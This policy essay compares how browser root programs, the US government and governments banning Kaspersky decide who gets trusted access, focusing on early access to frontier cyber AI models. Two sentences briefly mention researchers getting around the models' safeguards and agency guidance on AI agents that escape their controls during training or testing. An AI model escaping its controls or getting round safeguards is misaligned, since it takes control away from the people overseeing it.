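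I find the refusal itself easy to defend, since users would have had no way of knowing when DarkMatter betrayed them.

DarkMatter's complaint about the standard is stronger. Mozilla's policy mentioned risk to users, but no published rule at the time made ties to a surveillance business a ground for refusal. Wilson (2023), in *DRAFT*, later proposed written criteria to make such decisions "more deterministic" and hoped they would let Mozilla turn down some applicants before any public discussion. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations*, reasonable suspicion of close ties to a company that distributes spyware is now enough for refusal.

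In November 2022 the Washington Post reported that TrustCor, a certificate authority registered in Panama, shared officers with a company whose code had secretly collected data from phone apps. The researchers behind the story had found no false certificates, and TrustCor denied any wrongdoing. Mozilla questioned TrustCor in public, found its answers inadequate, and stopped trusting its certificates dated after November 30. Microsoft also withdrew its trust.

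Browser makers have gone further against a government. In July 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan began telling customers to install a state certificate that let the authorities read encrypted traffic to sites such as Facebook. No root store included the certificate, because Mozilla had refused an earlier Kazakh application after learning of the plan, so users were adding it themselves under pressure. Kazakhstan suspended the scheme in early August, and later that month Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate, even for people who had installed it.

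Mozilla's criteria also exclude any authority in a region that cannot use CCADB under the export terms of Salesforce, a US software company. US export law therefore limits who can vouch for websites worldwide, although no official approves individual entries on Mozilla's list.

### The European Union's attempt to limit refusals

In June 2021 the European Commission proposed changes to eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity. Article 45 would have required browsers to recognize "qualified" website certificates, which identify the legal entity running a site. National supervisors in the EU decide which authorities may issue them.

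Supporters wanted people to see whom they were dealing with online. Chrome and Firefox had stopped displaying company names prominently in 2019, saying that users took little notice of them. Supporters also objected that a handful of mostly American companies could overrule a European regulator on whether a European certificate authority was fit to operate. Chunghwa's removal later showed that this worry had some basis.

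Mozilla and several hundred security researchers answered that the proposal would stop browsers from removing a dangerous certificate authority. A government could place a cooperative authority on its national list and use it to read traffic across the EU, much as Kazakhstan had tried to do within its own borders. The supervisor responsible for intervening would belong to that same government.

The final regulation, which took effect in May 2024, still requires browser makers to recognize these certificates and display the identity information. They can take precautionary measures only when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the loss of integrity of particular certificates, and they must report their reasons in writing to the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the authority keep its status, it asks the browser maker to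 lift the measures.

The opponents won an important concession in the preamble, which preserves browser makers' freedom to secure connections with the technology they think best. Browser makers read this as letting them display a company's identity from a qualified certificate while still deciding through their own root programs whether the connection is safe. Without that reading, a browser maker might struggle to justify excluding DarkMatter or TrustCor under the precautionary clause alone, because neither was known to have issued false certificates.

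### Why the arrangement has been tolerable

Published rules helped less than one might expect, because they leave browser makers so much discretion. They mainly let outsiders, such as DarkMatter, notice when a browser maker departed from them.

Public evidence probably mattered most. Outsiders could find Symantec's bad certificates, and Chunghwa's failures were on record before Google acted on them. Public evidence also makes Google's conflict of interest easier to accept. Google runs a certificate authority, so every authority it removes is a competitor whose customers must go elsewhere. Anyone who suspects Google of removing authorities to reduce competition can compare how it handled one authority's incidents with how it handled another's, or its own.

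Having several independent programs provides a different kind of check. Google told Mozilla's community that it expected their two programs to disagree occasionally, and when they agree, as they did about Entrust, a commercial motive looks less likely. But any one of the four major browser programs can effectively block an authority, because no bank will buy a certificate that sets off warnings for most of its customers.

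Gradual removal protected the websites, which had done nothing wrong. They could replace their certificates on schedule, and the browser makers could act against a large authority without breaking a sizable part of the web. Mozilla keeps the right to act immediately when an authority has deliberately issued false certificates.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Early access to a cyber model differs from browser trust in that a defender needs approval from only one developer, and so does a criminal with a convincing business registration. Having more independent programs therefore helps applicants but leaves everyone else worse off, unless the developers share what they know about people they have removed.

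The evidence about cyber defenders is also far less public. A certificate is meant for strangers to see, whereas a bank has to keep its search for holes in its own network secret until it has fixed them. Usually only the developer can see how a defender uses the model, so nobody outside could have spotted an equivalent of Symantec's bad certificates.

Root programs are starting to handle confidential evidence themselves. For audit periods that begin on or after July 1, 2027, Mozilla will require each website authority to obtain a detailed report in which an auditor describes the authority's controls and how the auditor tested them. The report stays private, but the authority must give it to Mozilla within 30 days if asked, with only narrow redactions. An AI developer could ask the same of the organizations it admits. The developer would then know more about its customers, but the public would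 learn nothing about the developer. The developer therefore also needs an auditor who could read its refusals and removals and report whether it had followed its own rules.

Mozilla's timetable would be too slow for early AI access. CCADB allows three public discussions at once, each lasting at least six weeks, which makes at most about 26 a year. At that rate, the 150 or so organizations that joined Glasswing in June 2026 would have needed nearly six years. Even one application takes four to eight months, which could use up most of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic then expected its lead to last. Publicly debating the criteria, and a few disputed cases after the fact, would be more realistic than debating every applicant.

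Mozilla's test for suspicious companies would also work badly for choosing cyber defenders. Skill at breaking into other people's systems counts against a certificate authority, which doesn't need it, but firms that test their clients' defenses are hired for that skill.

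## How the United States government came to approve the list

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it consulted the US government but chose the members itself. By mid-July, according to press reports, Anthropic and OpenAI both needed the government's approval for their partners. In between, Congress passed no law on the subject, but President Trump signed an order inviting developers to cooperate, and the Commerce Department used export law in a way that led Anthropic to switch off its best models.

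### What the executive order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

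Section 3 of the White House order contains most of its text on access lists. Section 3(a) sets up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify. He has to consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement. They include the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. Developers learn the results "as appropriate".

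There are good reasons to classify the tests. Published tests would show foreign hackers which attacks the NSA worries about, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But classifying them also means that a company cannot work out for itself whether its next model will count.

Section 3(b) directs agencies to design, within 60 days, a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The order doesn't specify how long the remaining partners then have access before the public does.

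The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The order does not define a trusted partner. It states only that the purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which fits a regional hospital and almost any company whose network other people rely on. Section 2(c) tells the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue directives and guidance that ease access to covered models, where appropriate, for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, but it does not make any of them trusted partners. The order has no procedure for refusing or removing a partner. It names the official who designates models but not the one who chooses partners, and it does not specify who prevails if the developer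 and the government disagree.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this the most important clause because it ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, an idea then circulating in Washington. But the center also noted that such a regulator would need a government test for dangerous models in order to work.

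The disclaimer means only that the order itself creates no power to license. It does not forbid an agency to use a licensing power it already has, and Section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that other laws give to government departments. The Commerce Department has long had the power to require licenses for exports, and it used that power ten days later.

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Most executive orders contain such a clause. A hospital left off the list therefore cannot sue the government for ignoring the order's stated purpose. It would have to find another law that the government had broken.

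People who wanted compulsory reviews thought the order was too weak. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Senator Josh Hawley, who preferred his own bill for mandatory evaluations run by the Energy Department. Others expected the reviews to become compulsory in practice. When the order was signed, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, argued that the voluntary program was really an involuntary system of preapproval. By June 26, in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he thought he had been proved right.

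### The June letters

In an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that specified exports now need a license. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and they often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A chip company that receives one typically has to stop selling to a few buyers.

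The letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic on June 12 went much further. It required a license before any foreign national, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff, could access two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was meant for Glasswing members, and Fable 5 was its public version, which sent cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. The letter followed a report that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Glasswing's members, about 200 at the time, could not use Mythos 5 even if they were American.

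Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26, Lutnick restored access for some of them by removing the license requirement for "entities identified in Annex A" and for the foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, counted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, but did not list them. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The organizations in more than 15 countries that had joined Glasswing at the start of June therefore had to wait, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

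Annex A is the clearest case so far of a government keeping an access list. Lutnick had the final say on who was on the list and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and said that appropriate safeguards were in place, without giving details. The passages that Axios and Semafor quoted from the letter don't explain how the government chose the organizations or how others could ask to be added.

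The annex mattered for only four days, because on June 30 Lutnick announced that the department had reviewed the risks "now presented" by the two models and withdrawn the June 12 controls. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, could not establish which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic said it had added filters to Fable 5 that would block more cyber work and some ordinary coding. It also promised the government access to future models before release, information about misuse and resources for joint research.

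Lutnick's announcement did not mention bringing the controls back, but he kept the power to do so. His June 26 letter had reserved the right to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change", and the power to send such a letter comes from standing law. The executive order calls its path for companies voluntary, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

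### Whether using a model is an export

If letting someone use an AI model over the internet is not an export, the Commerce Department had no authority to require a license for it, and Annex A had no legal basis. Lawyers therefore looked closely at the grounds the June 12 letter cited.

The Commerce Department relied on two legal authorities to extend export controls to advanced AI models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

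Mayer Brown called the department's use of these powers novel. Earlier rules targeted a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The June letter treated the model itself as the controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify that item.

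A user of Mythos also never receives the model. She sends a request to a computer that Anthropic controls, and it returns text. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, so its sponsors presumably thought the bureau lacked that power.

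The government can answer that access may leak the technology a little at a time, because a foreign laboratory can put an enormous number of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compared this with ordinary software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules let a company give that version to a foreigner in the United States without a license. If that much leakage is acceptable, it is hard to see why possible distillation should turn a chat session into an export.

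Another reason the regulation on military intelligence was a poor fit is that it concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian engineer at an American bank. Mayer Brown accepted that the worry about foreign spy services had a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide rule based on it.

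The department could have written a public rule instead. Mayer Brown suggested a holding category in the export regulations, from which every developer could have learned which technical features concerned the government. Such a rule would also have applied to Anthropic's competitors.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit without a ruling

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and three colleagues from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, several of them relevant to anyone left off a list. The members asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who in the administration would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's process of interagency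 review and public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology.

The members asked for a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Annex A. Kessler answered part of the question in person in July, saying that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review a company's application for an export license, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler's reply, as reported, addresses the requirements for such a letter but not the process the members had found in the statute, which was one of the two grounds the department had cited.

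Members of both parties also showed some discomfort at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether the bureau should write rules in advance. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When members asked about the evidence, he said the bureau had relied on risk assessments by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in the same department.

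A court might have settled the legal question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company had built its product on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export and emergency-powers statutes. One of its arguments was that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law protects from such controls.

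The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on the merits, so the department can make the same claim in its next letter. Most companies that receive one would negotiate, as Anthropic did, to get a model back online in under three weeks instead of keeping it offline for months while they fight.

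### "Shared with" or "approved"

On the day Lutnick signed off on Annex A, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, though it had planned to open the model to everyone. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the change with the words "Bad news" and attributed it to a request from the US government. No one has reported that the government sent OpenAI an is-informed letter.

OpenAI and the press described the government's role differently. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had individually approved each name. Wingrove and Metz (2026) also wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI made the decision if it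 only shared the names, but it only nominated partners if the government approved them.

None of these accounts quotes the request, so the question remains open. In practice the difference may have been small. Two weeks earlier the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to take down its models, and OpenAI was unlikely to insist on a partner that officials objected to. Anthropic openly referred to an "approved set of providers" for Mythos 5.

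OpenAI warned that this kind of restricted release should not become the default and called it a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process. On July 8, after a twelve-day preview, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

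Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on July 17 that the administration was now dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, summarized the report and linked the change to a government program called Gold Eagle. By this account, the government had to approve the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House said participation was voluntary.

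Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but other evidence makes their account plausible. The export controls had lapsed by then, so no published legal requirement obliged either company to get government approval for its lists, yet Anthropic was still adding Glasswing members alongside US government partners in August. The word "dictating" probably overstates the government's later role. Since October, Anthropic has vetted applicants with the government only for its least restricted tier, which suggests that officials are not reading every application.

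### The framework nobody published

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework, and on August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not say what was in the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with a larger group of companies, and the White House planned to give details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

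The executive order does not prevent publication. It classifies the testing of models, including the threshold, but not the framework. The official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Because of this secrecy, developers that missed the briefing have to decide whether to join a program whose terms they haven't seen, as Semafor pointed out in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics warned the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start in the AI race. Many smaller developers publish their models for anyone to download, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that the White House had largely left such open-source developers out of the preview.

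Organizations that want to use the models defensively are even worse off, because the framework is supposed to cover the trusted partners. A company that could read it might learn whether to approach the developer, a federal agency or nobody, and what evidence to bring. Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

The framework also matters to people who will never apply. The order places conditions on the government's own early access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and use, and agencies were to spell them out in the framework. The public cannot see those conditions. They presumably determine whether the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, may use a model to search for exploits during those 30 days, and what it must do with the flaws it finds.

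In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the document to be published. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

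The same agencies have published a good deal on related subjects. On October 16 the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology released ten recommended practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance discusses failures in some detail, so the agencies evidently see no general need to keep their advice to AI companies private. They could also publish the rules for choosing partners while keeping the classified tests secret.

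On December 2 the administration's cyber officials issued a joint statement promising to give operators of critical infrastructure the information and capabilities they need, but it set no timelines or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The next day officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported milestones concerns who gets early access, and an auditor hired to monitor model safety has no obvious reason to review why a particular hospital was denied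 it.

### What a government can bring to the decision

A government can know things about an applicant that a developer can't find out. An identity check confirms that a telecom company exists, and a security certificate shows that it manages passwords properly, but neither would reveal that a foreign intelligence service has people inside it. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China. Outsiders can't judge whether the officials were right, but Anthropic would have had a hard time investigating this alone.

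The NSA can also run the same tests on every developer's models. Anthropic knows Mythos well but knows little about what OpenAI will release next month. An agency that can test both companies' models can judge whether holding one back still gives defenders any advantage.

Governments can also enforce a decision across the whole market. If Anthropic removed a firm for misuse, an agency that works with both companies could stop the firm from moving to OpenAI. The government can prosecute as well, which is a much stronger deterrent than closing an account. Section 4 of the executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

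The best argument for government approval is probably the public mandate. Choosing which hospitals and power companies get protection first is a public safety decision, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Officials also have to answer questions, as Kessler did, and Congress sets their budget. Even critics of the June 12 letter accept some of this. Anthropic wrote that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and harsh critic of the administration, conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

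### Whom the government answers to

The public mandate depends on people knowing who is on the list and what the rules were, because they can't vote against a bad list otherwise. The Center for American Progress warns that, without public rules or disclosure, a government could secretly admit the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It has no evidence that this has happened.

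An organization left off the list first has to find someone to complain to. The executive order has the developer and the government "collaborate", so the developer can blame officials for a refusal, while officials can answer that the program is voluntary and the developer chose its own customers, and both might be right. The order does not give a refused hospital the public discussion, written reasons and appeal that Mozilla, however imperfectly, gave DarkMatter.

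Going to court would be difficult. Section 5(c) rules out a claim based on the order. A hospital suing under another law would have to show that an agency had decided against it, but it would have only an email from a developer. Legion had an easier case because the government had put its order in a letter, which leaked.

Judges do sometimes review this administration's dealings with AI companies closely. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military uses of Anthropic's models, and Trump banned the company's products across the government. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that these measures were mostly unlawful. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reported her findings that the government had retaliated against a critic and denied the company the notice due process requires. But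 in September a divided federal appeals court in Washington decided that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported.

Even a wealthy company with a documented grievance got a mixed result after months of litigation. A small applicant without documents would do worse, and a head start of a few months would end before the first hearing.

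Congress could help by giving the government an explicit power with conditions attached. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Those conditions would mainly protect developers whose models the government restricts. An organization kept off an access list would need its own rights, such as written reasons for the refusal and a review by someone who had no part in it.

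## When governments exclude a security company: the Kaspersky bans

Kaspersky is a Moscow company best known for its antivirus software. Since 2017 several Western governments have banned its software from official computers or warned people against using it, because they feared Russia could use it for spying or sabotage. These governments used different legal powers and mostly published their reasons, so their decisions are a useful guide for an official who wants to keep a security firm off an access list because of the country it answers to.

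### Why antivirus software depends on trust

Eugene Kaspersky, who lives in Russia, founded the company in 1997, still runs it and owns most of it. By early 2014 it had roughly 9 percent of the US consumer security market, according to Forbes figures in bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026). The company presents its location as an advantage because many skilled hackers, including some with suspected links to Russian intelligence, work from the region.

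Antivirus software must be able to open any file on a computer to check it for malicious code. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine. It also keeps downloading updates from its maker, including patterns for recognizing known malware (signatures), and may send suspicious files back for analysis. Because updates can change the program, a customer who inspects it can't be sure what it will do later. In its FAQ, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) therefore calls trust in the maker decisive.

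Russian law makes Kaspersky harder to trust. Companies under Russian jurisdiction must help the Federal Security Service (FSB), a successor to the KGB, when it asks. The FSB could order Kaspersky to send a chosen customer a malicious update, search machines for particular documents, or withhold a virus signature so that Russian malware goes undetected. Kaspersky also scans machines worldwide, so it learns early about new flaws and knows which devices have them. Russian hackers could use that knowledge without Kaspersky planting anything, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), which explained the US Commerce Department's ban on the software.

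This last danger applies to early access. A security firm that uses a model like Mythos will find unpatched flaws in widely used software, and a state that can give the firm orders can demand a list of them.

### The 2017 directive

By the spring of 2017, US officials were openly suspicious of Kaspersky. Senator Marco Rubio asked six intelligence agency heads whether they would install its software on their own computers, and all six said no. On July 11 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed the company from its list of approved vendors, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017).

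On September 13 the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01. The department can order federal agencies to act against a "known or reasonably suspected" security risk, so it did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Agencies had 30 days to find the company's products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal, and they had to begin removing them after 90 days.

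The Department of Homeland Security told Kaspersky its concerns when it issued the directive. The *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave the company, and any other business that the directive harmed, until early November to reply with evidence. The Secretary was to answer in writing by mid-December, about when removals would start. Kaspersky argued that the department should have heard it before issuing the directive, SecurityWeek reported. A successful reply could have stopped the removals, but it would have come too late to protect the company's reputation.

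The department was also reviewing its own decision. Under the notice, the Assistant Secretary for Cybersecurity and Communications or another official would review Kaspersky's reply first. On November 14, while the review was still open, Assistant Secretary Jeanette Manfra told a House subcommittee that the directive was "a reasonable, measured approach".

Manfra gave three reasons for the ban: some Kaspersky officials' alleged ties to Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could force the company to help, and the broad access antivirus software has to the computers it protects. Anyone can check the second and third, but the first was an allegation about individuals, which the company denied.

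The directive's scope mostly matched these reasons. It exempted Kaspersky's threat reports and training courses, which do not give the company's software control of a customer's computer. It also exempted Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which posed the same danger but would have been hard for agencies to find.

### Why Congress's ban was not a punishment

Congress acted before the department finished its review. By November 16, less than two weeks after Kaspersky's deadline to reply, both houses had passed a defense authorization act that banned the company by name. Starting October 1, 2018, Section 1634 barred every part of the federal government from using "any hardware, software, or services" that Kaspersky had developed, even in part. The ban had no end date, and the section gave the company no way to get it lifted.

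Kaspersky sued over both measures. It challenged the directive under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, which the Constitution forbids. In England the term meant an act of Parliament that sentenced named people to death without a trial. American courts have extended it to laws that impose lesser punishments, such as banishment or exclusion from a profession, on people the legislature singles out.

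By this argument, Congress had labeled one company disloyal and taken away its government business, although no court had found it guilty. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) added that Homeland Security officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both suits in November 2018. The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether it punished the company. Writing for the court in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Tatel (2018) said the most important test is whether the burden is so disproportionate to the stated purpose that the purpose looks like a cover for punishment.

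He found no such mismatch. Congress had heard experts explain how Russia could use the software to get into federal computers, with or without the company's help, and removing a risky product is an ordinary response. Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". He also stressed that the ban covered only the government's own use of the products and that everyone else could still buy them.

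Kaspersky had suggested several milder measures, such as an expiry date, a requirement that it stop operating in Russia, or the ordinary process for barring contractors. Tatel concluded that each would have either protected federal computers less well or done little to help the company. Barring a contractor, for example, blocks new contracts but leaves software already sold in place. Kaspersky also argued that a fair law would have covered every security company that does business in Russia. Tatel answered that the experts had warned about Kaspersky in particular, and that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first.

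Kaspersky failed two further tests. The court found that losing one customer is nothing like banishment, and that a corporation doesn't feel disgrace as a person does. Kaspersky's only evidence of a wish to punish was a few public statements by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who sponsored the ban, and the court read them as concern for security.

The judges dismissed the case before any trial of the evidence. They consulted the congressional record only to see what Congress had been told, without deciding whether it was true or whether Kaspersky was dangerous. They also did not decide whether Homeland Security should have heard the company first, because section 1634 would have kept its products out even if they had struck down the directive. The decision would therefore give little help to either side if an agency excluded an organization from an access list without a hearing.

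### The 2024 sales ban

In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from selling cybersecurity products and antivirus software to anyone in the United States, ending the freedom that the court had stressed. The department relied on Executive Order 13873, which lets it block technology deals with companies subject to a "foreign adversary", and the department's regulations list Russia as one. This was the first such prohibition under the order, according to International Trade Insights (2024).

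The procedure was much more careful and much slower than in 2017. The Justice Department referred the matter in August 2021, and Commerce demanded documents in May 2022 and met the company twice that year. In October 2023 it sent Kaspersky a preliminary decision with reasons. The company briefed officials in December and replied in writing in January 2024. After the final decision, Kaspersky had a month to stop new sales and could keep updating existing customers' software until September 29. By contrast, the department published no findings with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

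Commerce reviewed Kaspersky's documents, public sources and unclassified information from other agencies. Its central point, which Kaspersky did not contest, was that the company is subject to Russian jurisdiction and has to comply with FSB requests. Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately collect sensitive data on Americans and said its staff in Russia saw only data that could not be tied to a person. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security answered that managers could change the company's internal policies at will. It also pointed to Kaspersky's license agreements, which listed device identifiers and location among the data collected.

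Kaspersky offered to change its US operations and staffing and to add technical safeguards. The department rejected these offers mainly because engineers outside the United States would still write the code and control the updates. The department's detailed answers are in an appendix that it withheld to protect business secrets, so outsiders can read why it rejected the offers but can't see exactly what Kaspersky proposed.

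The bureau also considered it irrelevant whether Kaspersky's software was good at catching viruses, because a product can protect each of its customers and still give a hostile state a means of attack. A skilled applicant for early access could be refused for the same reason.

The sales ban, like the 2017 directive, does not cover threat reports, training and advice that are purely informational. CISA's *BOD 17-01* wrongly describes the ban as having no exceptions.

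Kaspersky announced that it would close its US business. The government also restricted exports to several Kaspersky companies, and the Treasury sanctioned 12 of Kaspersky's senior staff. In December 2025 the Treasury removed one of them, Kirill Astrakhan, from its sanctions list after his lawyers argued that his work posed no threat, bne IntelliNews reported. Section 1634 gives the company no similar way to have its ban lifted.

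### Germany warned but did not ban

On March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BSI advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It reasoned that a Russian manufacturer could attack its customers, be pressured to do so, or be used in someone else's attack without knowing it (BSI 2022). The agency also urged users to plan the change carefully, because anyone who simply switched off the software might be left unprotected (Berliner Zeitung, *Bundesamt warnt vor Nutzung russischer Kaspersky-Software*).

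The BSI issued the warning without proof of a concrete threat from the products, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted. Kaspersky replied that the decision was political and had no technical basis, according to Basic Thinking's *BSI warnt vor russischer Antivirensoftware Kaspersky* (2022). A court in Cologne refused its request for an urgent order against the warning. The Higher Administrative Court in Münster dismissed its appeal on April 28 and held that the warning was lawful, as BornCity's *OLG court ruling* reported. The Federal Constitutional Court then declined to hear the case because Kaspersky had not yet tried all its other legal remedies. Kaspersky had not started a full lawsuit by February 2026, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*, so no German court has examined the evidence at length.

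A government warning can badly hurt a company even without a ban. Kaspersky's German business fell by around 80 percent, according to a Der Spiegel report cited by bne IntelliNews. When the United States banned sales in 2024, the BSI kept its warning, but a German sales ban was not under consideration, according to heise online's *BSI*. Canada also took a limited measure in 2023, removing the software from government mobile devices. Kaspersky says that Spain's national cryptology center has placed two of its product types in the high-security level of the center's catalog. If so, one NATO government endorsed products that another had banned.

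German law now requires the BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. In January 2026 Kaspersky demanded that the BSI remove its warning under this rule. *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of emails from Michels, the company's head of public affairs in Europe, quotes minutes of a BSI leadership meeting that Kaspersky obtained through a freedom of information request. At that meeting, in December 2025, one department head reportedly argued that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason and that the facts had not changed. Michels also wrote that the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it.

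These are a lobbyist's selections from files he considers incomplete. If the quotations are accurate, though, only one of the two arguments concerns security. Russian law and the war had not changed, so the original danger remained. Whether withdrawing the warning would embarrass the agency is irrelevant to users' security. A BSI spokesperson said only that the reasons in the warning still applied. Heise online found that nobody had substantiated the suspicion of a political motive, although the BSI had coordinated closely with the interior ministry in 2022. Other critics thought the agency had waited far too long.

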